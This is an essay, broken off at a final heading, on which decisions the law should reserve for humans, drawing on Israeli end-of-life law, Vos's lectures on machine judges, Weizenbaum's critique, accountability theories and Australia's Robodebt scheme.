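# Which decisions should the law reserve for humans? Lethal force, euthanasia, judging and voting

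## What it means to reserve a function for humans

Law and custom have long left people to decide whom an army attacks, whether a patient's request to die is valid, who wins a lawsuit, and how to vote. A *reserved function* is a decision or act that the law allows only a human to perform. Until recently, legislators had little reason to write such a rule, because only humans could do the job. But the strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Inability is therefore no longer the main reason to keep machines from making a decision. People disagree about whether there are other reasons, and which decisions those reasons cover.

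### The steps of a decision

When a patient cannot breathe without a ventilator and can no longer speak for herself, her doctors and family may consider switching it off. That decision has at least six steps, and a machine could take over any of them. The State of Israel's *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* (2005) sets out most of these steps and specifies who takes each.

The Israeli law gives the first step, gathering the facts, to a "responsible physician", usually the head of the department treating the patient or a specialist the hospital appoints. That physician, or someone the physician authorises, must search a database for any instructions the patient left, a task that software could do.

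Two kinds of prediction follow, one about the patient's illness and the other about what she would want. The law counts a patient as terminally ill only if the responsible physician is satisfied that the illness is incurable and that the patient will not live more than six months even with treatment. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that relatives and other stand-ins often guess a patient's wishes wrongly. Some researchers have proposed adapting a language model to the patient's emails, posts and other digital traces so that it can predict her wishes instead. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that this helps, because people can read any real evidence of the patient's wishes in the traces for themselves. Without such evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people tend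 to want.

A recommendation goes further than a prediction because it requires weighing the possible outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of recovery is not enough to determine whether treatment should continue. Researchers are also working on AI support for this step, including the choice between continuing and withdrawing life-sustaining therapy (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*). A decision settles what will be done, and it can be separated from the steps before it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) defends AI predictions of patients' wishes only as one component of the decision. In Israel, the responsible physician decides on the treatment, within the limits of the patient's known wishes, and must record the reasons.

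Most people picture the step of carrying out the decision, such as flipping a switch, and Israeli law on life support treats this step unusually. It forbids anyone to withdraw continuous treatment, such as ventilation, where that is liable to cause the patient's death, but it lets doctors refrain from renewing cyclical treatment, such as dialysis. It also counts treatment as cyclical if someone has planned in advance to run it in cycles "using appropriate technological means". Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, traces the idea to 1978, when the manager of a religious Jewish hospital asked its rabbi about putting timers on ventilators. Staff would keep resetting the timer until they decided to end life support, then let it run out, and the ventilator would stop without anyone switching it off.

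Under the trial plan in Hadassah Medical Center's *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer*, the device stops the ventilator at a set time and keeps the patient on steady air pressure, and the staff may choose not to reconnect her. The trial seems to have gone slowly. In The Jerusalem Post's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, a doctor complained of technical problems and could not predict when the timers would become available. The legal design is instructive even if the device never works well. It leaves the decision to humans and gives the final act to a machine because no human may perform it.

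The remaining step is review, which can come before or after the act. In Israel, a hospital committee hears disputes about dying patients, and the responsible physician must act to keep the patient alive while a dispute is open. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, allowed doctors to stop tube-feeding Anthony Bland, who had been permanently unconscious since the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. Lord Keith agreed with the lower courts that hospitals should, at least for the time being, bring such cases to a judge before acting.

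A legislature that wants to keep life support "in human hands" therefore has to choose which step to reserve. It might let software estimate survival but require a doctor to decide. It might let software decide but give the family a right to have a human committee review the decision. Or it might require only that a human perform the final act, which is all that many people care about with killing in war. Each of these rules reserves something for humans, but each would permit things that the others forbid.

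A *machine-made decision* takes effect without a human having decided the individual case. In a *machine-assisted decision*, a human formally decides after receiving a machine's analysis, draft or recommendation. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of the civil courts of England and Wales, gave an example of each in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026). eBay reportedly resolves 90% of its some 60 million disputes a year with no human intervention, so those decisions are machine-made. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute hearings, offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, so the award is machine-assisted. Vos finds the line between the two kinds the most difficult problem in this area, because a reviewer who is short of time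 and money may end up approving whatever the machine drafts.

### Vos's spectrum

In his Blackstone Lecture in Oxford, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (November 2024), Vos set out a way of sorting decisions. He imagined a spectrum of tasks that machines can do or will soon be able to do.

The decisions at the left-hand end are broadly mechanical, such as setting the amount of a pension or benefit, or the damages for a personal injury. Vos expected people to become fairly relaxed about machines making these decisions, particularly if they could appeal to a human judge. In a later Edinburgh lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he cited in support a report by French academics that recommended courts consider algorithmic systems for compensation claims.

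Legal advice and other complex work fall in the middle. Part of the problem is that an AI may produce an opinion or a draft judgment in minutes, but a lawyer or judge may need days or even weeks to check whether it is right.

Vos called the cases at the far end "peculiarly human". His examples were whether to remove a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life-support machine, whether provocation that caused severe emotional distress should make a murder less serious, and how far emotional mitigation should reduce a sentence. In 2024 he thought most people would find it inconceivable that a machine should take such decisions, or perhaps even assist with them, because they depend on empathy. Six months later, his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) described that claim as "perhaps too unequivocal", since some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of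 a decision about custody or the end of a life.

The spectrum is a good first sketch, but it is hard to draw a line on it, as Vos admits. Calculating damages is mostly arithmetic, yet an injured pedestrian who receives less than she expected may be badly upset. The spectrum also ranks whole cases, although the steps of a single case can lie far apart on it. Switching off life support is at the peculiarly human end, but estimating whether the patient will live six months is statistical work, much closer to the pension end. Similarly, a judge may listen to a defendant's account of a terrible childhood and then have to subtract the days already spent in custody from the sentence.

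By 2026, Vos seems to give a decision's place in the chain of review at least as much weight as its subject matter. In Edinburgh he contrasted a government that uses AI to set the amount of a pension with the court that hears the final challenge to that amount. Both decisions concern the same pension, and perhaps the same sum, but the court is the citizen's last chance. Vos wants a human to decide there unless the citizen has given up that right with full information and after proper legislation.

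The Blackstone Lecture names three factors that should determine how far along the spectrum machines may advise or decide: people's confidence in the technology, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental human rights. On confidence, Vos observed that people already live with many algorithms, in government departments and on social media, and trust them partly because they believe a court will hear their case if something goes wrong. On cost, he feared that humans would lack the resources to challenge a machine's answer. On ethics, he doubted that anyone would want machines to take every decision, however capable they were, but said he could not tell which decisions belonged in which category.

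Of these factors, confidence and cost mostly help to predict what people will tolerate. In Durham, Vos gave the example of speed cameras. When he was at school, the prevailing view was that the public would never accept them, and now hardly anyone notices them. That is a good reason to expect people to get used to machine judges, but does little to show that they should. If a machine is cheap and everybody trusts it, a legislature could justify refusing it only by the ethical factor.

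### Can it, may it, and who answers for it?

Much of the argument about machines and human decisions runs together three questions that are better kept apart.

One question is whether a machine can do the job well. This is an empirical question, and the answer changes from year to year. Vos said in Durham that many of the lawyers he talks to do not believe legal work will ever have highly capable AI that is free of significant invention of facts and cases. If they were right, there would be little need for a special rule, because ordinary standards of competence would already exclude the machine. It is harder to decide whether to reserve a job for humans when a machine does it at least as well as they do.

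Whether a machine *may* do the job is a question of law and ethics that good performance does not settle. Vos expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones in many areas, but he thinks an AI probably cannot be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. These opinions are consistent, even if he is wrong about the Convention, where he says he sees both sides.

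The remaining question is who answers for the result. The person who may have to explain a bad decision, pay for it or be punished for it need not be the one who made it. Vos noted in Sydney that official guidance in many countries holds judges personally responsible for their decisions, whether or not they used a machine. A British legal taskforce that he chairs said in July 2026 that a business is likely to be liable under English law if its chatbot harms consumers by giving them false information. Presumably nobody at the business chose the chatbot's words, so it is possible to sue someone over a decision made by a machine. It is a separate question whether being open to a lawsuit is enough when the decision is to imprison a person or bomb a building.

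Lord Goff's speech in the Bland case shows that the three questions can have different answers even when no computer is involved. He compared a doctor who discontinues life support with an interloper who maliciously switches off the machine. The interloper, he said, might perform exactly the same act. He can do it as well as the doctor, and the patient dies in both cases, but he is not allowed to do it. The two also answer for different things. The law treats the doctor as allowing the patient to die of an existing condition, which is lawful if it breaches no duty to the patient. It treats the interloper as actively stopping the doctor from prolonging the patient's life.

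### Reservations among humans

Legal rules already depend on who performs an act as well as on how the act turns out. The law lets only doctors do some things, only judges do others, and only citizens do still others. Reserving a function for human beings as such is new, and the older reservations help with drawing that boundary less than one might expect, because they rest on quite different grounds.

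Medicine is reserved to doctors largely because they have the training. To the extent that training is the reason, a machine that diagnosed and treated better than doctors would have a fair claim to practise. (Lord Goff gave a different reason, that the doctor has a duty to care for the patient and the interloper is obstructing it.) Judges also need training, but they hold an office too, with a lawful appointment and protection from outside pressure, and skill alone gives nobody the right to judge in their place. Expertise is almost irrelevant to serving on a jury. Australia's constitution requires a jury for trials on indictment for federal offences, and jurors are ordinary members of the public who may know no law. Voting depends even less on ability. A foreign professor of politics usually cannot vote in a national election, however well informed she is, while a citizen who has never read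 a manifesto can.

These examples show that a legal system can sensibly exclude a capable actor, but since the interloper and the professor are both human, they don't show that not being human is ever the reason to exclude one. Some existing rules also exclude machines more or less by accident. The Israeli statute gives its central decisions to a physician, defined as a licensed physician, and its drafters in 2005 are unlikely to have been thinking of AI. Legislatures now have to decide whether to keep such accidental exclusions, and for that they need a reason to require a human.

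There are four competing views on whether, and why, the law should reserve a function for humans. The first is that some acts require human feeling and conscience, so a machine should not stop a patient's ventilator, even if it would choose the right patient and the right moment. The second is that public power over a person is legitimate only if a human answers for its use. The third, opposed to both, is that the better decision-maker should decide, whether human or machine, because a rule that keeps worse decisions in place also harms people. The fourth is that the people affected by the decision should choose, and may insist on a human or knowingly accept a machine.

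## The view that some acts need human feeling and conscience

People who want to keep machines away from sentencing or life support often start from something that machines lack. A judge who spares an offender needs mercy, they argue, and a doctor who ends life support needs to know what death is. For sentencing, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Deciding whether to spare an offender requires the capacity for mercy.
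2. Machines do not have that capacity.
3. The law should not give a job to anything that lacks a capacity the job requires.
4. So the law should not let machines decide whether to spare an offender.

The same argument can be made about empathy or conscience instead of mercy, and about jobs other than sentencing. Its weak point is the word "requires", which can mean at least three things.

The view that some acts need human feeling can be read in three ways. On the *quality version*, a merciful judge passes better sentences than a judge without mercy. On the *meaning version*, only a person can show mercy to another person, so a machine could hand down exactly the right sentence without being merciful to anybody. On the *loss version*, humans have to keep doing the job themselves because a society that gives it up will get worse at mercy or think less of people. The loss version doesn't require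 the premise that machines lack mercy, since people could fall out of the habit even if the machine that replaced them was merciful.

The three versions are easy to confuse, and most people who defend this view hold more than one, though each version needs different evidence. Researchers could test the quality version by comparing criminal sentences, but that would not settle the meaning version.

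### What do judges know?

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Users believed it was intelligent, which worried him. According to *Judging Computation*, he felt like a heretic among AI researchers once he began to question their work. He was born in Germany, and remembering how academics there had behaved under Hitler made it hard for him to do nothing. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) described it as a book about the immorality of giving computers "tasks that ought to be done only by humans".

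One of those tasks was judging. Weizenbaum had heard John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, ask what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing", so he saw no objection to building machines that decide cases. Weizenbaum thought the question itself obscene. He granted that a machine might sometimes reach the correct decision, but on a basis that no human should accept, a claim that the philosopher James Moor later disputed.

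Weizenbaum bases his case on how people come to know things. In a passage reprinted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he wrote that some knowledge depends on having a human body, and that putting it into symbols always loses something that matters for some human purposes. Other knowledge, he argued, comes only from "having been treated as human beings by other human beings". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, adds his distinction between deciding, which is calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotion.

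Weizenbaum claimed that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence will always be "alien" to some human affairs. McCarthy read the book as denying that computers could reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum pointed to the page where he had said that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence.

McCarthy argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that people who can neither see nor hear have very different experiences from everyone else, yet those who overcome the handicap arrive at a surprisingly similar view of the world. This is a good point against the idea that understanding people takes a standard set of experiences. It weakens Weizenbaum's other claim less, because a deaf-blind child has a human body and, with luck, a family and teachers who treat her as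 a human being.

It is still unclear how the missing knowledge helps a judge. Most judges have never spent a night in prison, and no doctor has experienced death, so they have to work out what these are like from their own smaller fears and losses. A machine presumably has no fears to work from, but it has been trained on far more writing by prisoners and the bereaved than any judge has read. In 1976, programmers had to write information down as data or rules for a computer to use it. Language models now learn a great deal that nobody set out to teach them. Something essential may still be missing, but on the quality version of the view, the lack would have to affect the decisions, so one has to examine them to find out.

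### Feeling as a qualification

Many humans who hold these offices don't have much of this feeling. Weizenbaum himself gave the awkward example of surgeons. He wrote that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient, and that after enough years many surgeons come to see patients, and eventually everyone, as objects. He meant this as a criticism, and thought a surgeon should hold on "somewhere in his inner being" to the patient as a whole person. But hospitals don't check whether surgeons do this, and a patient with a burst appendix may not care. A judge who has never felt sorry for a defendant is likewise as secure in office as a kind one.

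Feeling can also make decisions worse. A judge who sympathises easily will probably sympathise more with people who remind her of her own children, or who cry convincingly, than with a victim who isn't in the room. English judges swear to do right "without fear or favour, affection or ill will", so the law already asks them to put some of their feelings aside. Opponents of women jurors used to argue that women were too emotional for the work, so it would be odd to treat emotion now as what qualifies humans to do it.

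The best reply is that empathy helps a judge understand a defendant, whether or not it should influence her ruling. A judge who can imagine being nineteen and terrified may realise that a defendant is silent out of fear, not defiance. She can still apply the law strictly. A judge with little empathy will miss such things more often. The legal system tolerates such judges because appeal courts catch some of their mistakes and most of their colleagues have more empathy.

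I think most people who have watched a good judge at work would accept some of this argument. But in this argument empathy matters as a way of getting the facts right, and a machine might get them right some other way.

In a lecture in Oxford, Vos said that machines do not have empathy, but predicted that they would fairly soon handle complex tasks with "varying elements of human empathy" at least as reliably as people do.

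The quality version is also open to doubt because it is a forecast that machines cannot decide well without feeling, and forecasts of this kind have often failed. *Humor, Ethics, and Dignity* (2019) treats humour and ethics as distinctively human because both depend on a grasp of context that machine-learning algorithms supposedly lack. Seven years later, language models can explain most jokes. Defenders can reply that people considered mercy and love distinctively human long before anyone built a computer, and that losing an item such as chess changes little. Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, recalls that the Go program AlphaGo surprised even its developers when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and sees no serious threat to human dignity in that. The defenders' reply is fair, but it gives up on performance as the test.

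### What people would lose

Weizenbaum objected to psychotherapy by machine even if the machine did it well. Prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, he wrote, but it does harm as well. He feared that patients treated by a program would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of what it means to be human that would do too much damage to human culture.

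McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities, which makes the damage part of assessing the treatment. He proposed a public debate at MIT on questions including whether it would be immoral to try to write a psychiatric program if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects. Such testing is a good answer to the worry about patients but not much of one to the worry about culture, because a trial that follows patients cannot detect a change in how everybody else thinks about people. It is also hard to say what would detect such a change.

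Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, holds that humans express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and that regulators must therefore protect the conditions in which people learn and practise making such choices. A culture of reliance on smart machines might erode those conditions. He proposes international agencies to watch for this damage and national commissions to help each society settle its own terms for using the machines. He does not want to destroy them, as the people of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* did.

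Pope Leo XIV fears a similar erosion in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching on AI. He writes that AI in war will accustom people to the idea that violence is inevitable and only needs optimising. He also thinks the main danger of artificial companionship is that people may gradually stop wanting human company, rather than that they may mistake a program for a person.

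These fears are reasonable, but they are a poor guide to which functions to reserve for humans. Replacing every judge in a country with machines would deprive only a few thousand people of practice in mercy, far fewer than if everyone asked an AI assistant whether to forgive a relative. The loss version is therefore a better argument for keeping juries and voting, which involve ordinary people, than for keeping professional judges. Courts are public, however, and people may learn what mercy is partly by seeing judges show it, though neither Weizenbaum nor Brownsword offers a way to measure this.

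If a machine would pass fairer sentences than a human judge, the loss version would also be hard to justify to defendants. Some might serve an extra year in prison for the sake of everyone else's character.

### Mercy between persons

In Durham, Vos said that machines "cannot actually show mercy or sympathy" and cannot laugh or cry. The word "actually" is important because he had already accepted that machines might decide as reliably as judges, so he cannot have meant only that their sentences would be too harsh. He also admitted that humans are products of their upbringing much as machines are products of their training. The difference, he insisted, is that people value the idiosyncratic qualities that make them human. He used this point to argue that an AI is not a proper tribunal, but the point applies more widely.

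Leo XIV explains further why mercy might need a person. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He grants that they can simulate empathy, and that this can sometimes help people, but says simulated words cannot build a relationship. He extends the argument to public decisions about jobs, credit and services. When an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the judgment, he argues, compassion and forgiveness disappear as "real political actions".

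On killing, he argues that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, and concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. (Whether a machine's choice also violates the dignity of the person it kills is a further dispute.) "Otherwise irreversible" certainly includes switching off a ventilator and, on a strict reading, prison, because a court cannot give back the years served.

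His address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), has a shorter list and possibly a weaker rule. He began by saying that certain decisions must never be delegated. He then asked that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", in the English wording given by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Requiring oversight is different from forbidding delegation, because a hospital could let software decide when to end treatment, give a doctor the power to overrule it, and claim with some justification to have oversight. He was firmer on weapons, and urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

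An obvious objection is that a good imitation would do if the defendant could not tell the difference. A letter of condolence suggests an answer. It comforts a widow because she believes that somebody thought about her husband and sat down to write. If she learns that a program sent it, much of the comfort goes, although the words are the same. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about pretended sympathy. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he thought the pretence turned an encounter that might have changed both parties into an alienating one. But a defendant whose sentence is cut by two years serves two years less whether a person or a program made the cut, so the meaning version explains only part of what a defendant wants from a judge.

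Another objection is that machines might one day have real feelings. Leo XIV himself warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that the internal workings of these systems remain largely unknown, which fits poorly with his flat denial that they experience anything. In his defence, the denial rests mainly on the fact that they have no body and do not grow up among other people, and a machine that proves a theorem still lacks both. Still, if a machine did come to feel pity, the meaning version would give no reason to exclude it. The law can reasonably wait for better evidence than a machine's own account of its feelings, because a system that has learned from human writing can produce the words of pity whether or not it feels any.

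Some people may not want pity from anyone. Vos softened his claim that people would never accept machines making peculiarly human decisions because others put this point to him. He still doubted that people would accept this easily, and added that in cases about children or the end of a life, the right answer may matter less than whether society accepts the outcome and empathises with it.

The concession weakens a prediction about public opinion more than it weakens the argument about mercy. A father in a custody case who expects the judge to favour mothers wants a judge without that particular feeling, but he may still want somebody to listen to him. Some people, though, presumably want a judge with no feelings at all, and it is hard to see how a judge's capacity for sympathy benefits someone who doesn't want it. The meaning version therefore supports offering people a human more strongly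 than it supports forbidding them a machine.

With that limit, the meaning version is stronger than the other two. The quality version weakens each time machines improve, and the loss version depends on harms to culture that nobody knows how to measure. The meaning version does not depend on machines being bad at anything, but it covers fewer decisions than its supporters tend to suppose. It gives a reason for a human to hear and answer a plea for mercy, but not for a human to estimate a patient's chance of survival or subtract days in custody from a sentence.

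The cold judge is also a problem for the claim that mercy requires feeling. On that view, a judge who lets an offender off out of habit shows no mercy, and many other human decisions fail the same test. A better account is that mercy requires somebody who is entitled to punish, could have done so, and chooses not to. A cold judge can then show mercy, as can a minister who signs a pardon without emotion. But this account removes feeling from an argument that began with it. The argument now requires only that the person with the authority to decide actually makes the decision, which a judge who signs whatever a machine drafts does not do, however warm-hearted she is.

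## The view that public power needs a human who answers for it

People who hold that public power needs a human who answers for it would keep some decisions for humans even if machines made them better, because nobody can blame a machine, punish it or vote it out. They point to the authority of judges, which matters more than temperament if a judge can show mercy without feeling any. The state gave the judge her power to punish, an appeal court can correct her, and she can lose her office if she behaves badly enough.

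*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that better results are not enough, because people under an undemocratic government do not govern themselves, even if it makes them better off than a democratic one would. The paper argues that the same is true when a technology company that answers to no voter designs the software behind a public administration's decisions. Even if the company's managers are more reliable than democratically appointed officials, the country has become a benign technocracy. This argument is mostly about who chose the goals, so it has less force against software that a ministry writes itself to pursue goals set by parliament. Excluding that software too requires a further argument about the individual decision.

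### The non-delegable core

Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, offer one. Their *non-delegable core* consists of the functions of government that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, whatever AI is able to do. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea and give four criteria. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, a welfare determination and the referral of a child to protection services. In such cases a human must be present in the act of deciding, and it is not enough to supervise from a distance or review the output afterwards. (Spanish and Italian public lawyers defend a related doctrine, the reserve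 of humanity.)

The theory distinguishes answerability from accountability. A system is *answerable* if people can log its outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. *Accountability* requires somebody who is responsible for the decision and can be punished, removed or overruled. In a parliamentary system, the chain of accountability runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters. If the chain stops at a machine, nobody can be held accountable. Unlike Weizenbaum, who objected that computers lack compassion and wisdom, Engin and colleagues leave open whether humans have better judgment, and their claim does not depend on how good the machine's decisions are.

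The test fits some human decision-makers badly. Jurors give no reasons for a verdict, and English law has not punished them for one since 1670. Judges are deliberately made hard to remove. An appeal court can often overrule a judge, but it could also overrule a machine. Defenders can reply that a jury's authority comes from the public, to which jurors belong. That is a fair defence of juries, but it makes punishment and dismissal less important than they are in the theory.

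Removing a single post from a platform rarely violates anyone's fundamental rights, but software that removes and ranks millions of posts can narrow what the public can read and discuss. Engin and colleagues count such patterns as an aggregate part of the core. For these, they want an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a human in each decision. That is sensible, but it stretches the word "non-delegable", since a machine still makes every decision and humans only oversee the overall pattern.

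### What the authors say to their critics

Critics can say that humans already decide, because humans wrote the rules. If parliament passes a formula and a ministry programs it, the software applies a human decision much as a clerk would. Engin and colleagues reply that the core consists of decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules in advance. When software applies a principle to circumstances its writers never imagined, those writers did not decide the outcome.

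The reply works for moral judgment that nobody can specify beforehand, but a decision has to meet only one of the four criteria. Taking part of a person's tax refund to repay a debt is coercive, and a legislature can specify exactly when to do it, so the reply does not help there. It is more persuasive against systems that learn from data, because nobody wrote their rules.

Another suggestion is to have a second AI oversee the first. Engin and colleagues answer that this adds another layer of oversight without making a person answerable. They are right, almost by definition, if the second AI is supposed to be the accountable party. But it can still help a human inspector, who cannot look into forty thousand decisions a day but can look into forty that a monitoring program flags as suspicious. Engin and colleagues themselves want automated monitoring for this purpose.

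*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) would go further and borrow from administrative law, which has long dealt with expert agencies that outsiders struggle to oversee. Under "hard look" review, for example, American courts closely examine an agency's reasons. AI systems that govern would likewise have to give reasons, follow set procedures and respond to public comments. But the paper suggests that some matters, such as autonomous AI in the military, may need humans to design the rules or closely oversee their design.

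The objection the authors take most seriously is that a well-designed algorithm is more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept all of this, but say that it improves answerability without changing accountability. For example, a log may show exactly why a program refused bail, but nobody can hold the log responsible for the decision.

The distinction is real, but it does not settle how much accountability is worth. Engin and colleagues also write that a state fails its public by declining to use a capable system that would materially improve outcomes. If an accountable official wrongly detains more people than the program would, it is hard to see why the extra detainees should be content that somebody could dismiss the official. Engin and colleagues do not explain why they should be.

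### Where the core ends

Taken separately, the four criteria cover most of what governments do. A parking fine is coercive. A tax bill affects the right to property, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Almost any delay is irreversible for somebody. Vos's view of benefits is incompatible with that of Engin and colleagues. He put benefits at the mechanical end of his spectrum, but they name a single welfare determination among the decisions that no government may delegate.

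In a footnote, Engin and colleagues narrow the first criterion to rights whose violation no later remedy can adequately repair. They leave the exact boundary in criminal justice, immigration, welfare and child protection to others. In welfare, a pensioner who is underpaid £20 can be repaid with interest, but a man who loses his whole income for two months may lose his home, and a refund will not reverse that. By this test, whether a welfare decision belongs in the core would depend on the sum, the delay and what else the person has to live on.

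A legislature could also reserve for humans only decisions that meet several of the criteria. Imprisoning someone or taking a child from its parents arguably meets all four, while a parking fine meets one. This would give a short, usable list, but it would depart from the authors' text, which joins the criteria with "or".

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy whoever judges should be liable to be judged, a condition they call *role-reversibility*. This argument for human judges does not depend on anyone's power to dismiss them. A juror who convicts a neighbour of assault lives under the same law, and another jury could one day try her. The thought "there but for the grace of god" makes judgment part of self-rule, something citizens do to one another and might have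 to undergo. A machine cannot stand trial, so they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges, however accurate, until it has robot defendants.

Their main example is the criminal jury, which fits well because jurors and defendants come from the same public. They do not claim that juries arose for this reason. Professional judges fit less well. In English law only a mother can commit infanticide, yet a man may preside at her trial. An immigration judge who is a citizen can uphold deportations for her whole career, but she cannot be deported herself. In both cases, the law makes it impossible for the judge to face what the person in front of them faces.

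One could loosen the requirement so that a judge need only be liable to some charge under the same legal system. The man judging the infanticide trial would then qualify, since a court could try him for murder, but that liability does little to help him imagine the defendant's situation. The looser requirement admits nearly every human judge and excludes machines, but it loses much of what made the idea attractive.

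Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end is presumably restraint. Legislators who had to appear before the machine judge they adopted would have a reason to make it fair, perhaps a better one than the immigration judge has. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, treat role-reversibility as a matter of duty, which holds even if machines produce better results by every measure. They argue that it makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Their case therefore relies on the claim that only a person can show mercy, and it has the same limits as that claim.

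Role-reversibility does identify a danger that accountability may not prevent. Officials who can be dismissed may still write a rule that could never hurt them.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the figures their employers had given the tax office. Recipients had to explain any mismatch. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period it covered and calculated a debt from the result.

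Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefit. Her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned money while on benefit and to owe some of the benefit back, although she declared everything correctly. Averaging gives the right answer for a civil servant on a steady salary.

Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that made 57 recommendations. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her overview (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

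Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It paid about A$112 million in a first settlement, and the court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. In 2015 ministers had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

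Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt as a case in which the government progressively removed human review, and there is good evidence that removing staff mattered. For years, officials had used the same tax data only as a reason to investigate further. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay details. Officers used averaging sparingly, and often with the recipient's agreement.

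After September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to find payslips up to five years old or accept a figure based on their average income. By late January 2017 the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during this phase. Administrative Law Matters' *Artificial Administration in Action* likewise treats the move away from professional judgment as central to the scandal.

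But averaging was unlawful whoever did it. Before the online system existed, staff ran a version of the scheme by hand and also used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. When the online system failed, the department brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the averaging continued until November 2019. The student would have received the same bill from a clerk told to average, and no bill from a fully automatic system that used her real fortnightly pay.

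Several people also noticed the error, but this had little effect. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

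The unlawful rule made the debts wrong, and removing the staff let the government issue hundreds of thousands of them. The old compliance officers had been useful because they investigated. Robodebt is therefore good evidence that somebody or something should establish the facts before the state takes a person's money, but it gives little reason to think that a human signature on each notice would have helped.

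The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation are consistent with this reading. They include a clear path to review, plain explanations, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. They do not require a human to decide every case, although iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the report's call for systems designed "with human agency at its centre". The auditing body resembles the monitor that Engin and colleagues want for aggregate patterns. It might have stopped Robodebt, which the tribunal could not do because it ruled on one debt at a time.

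### Can a ministry answer for its machine?

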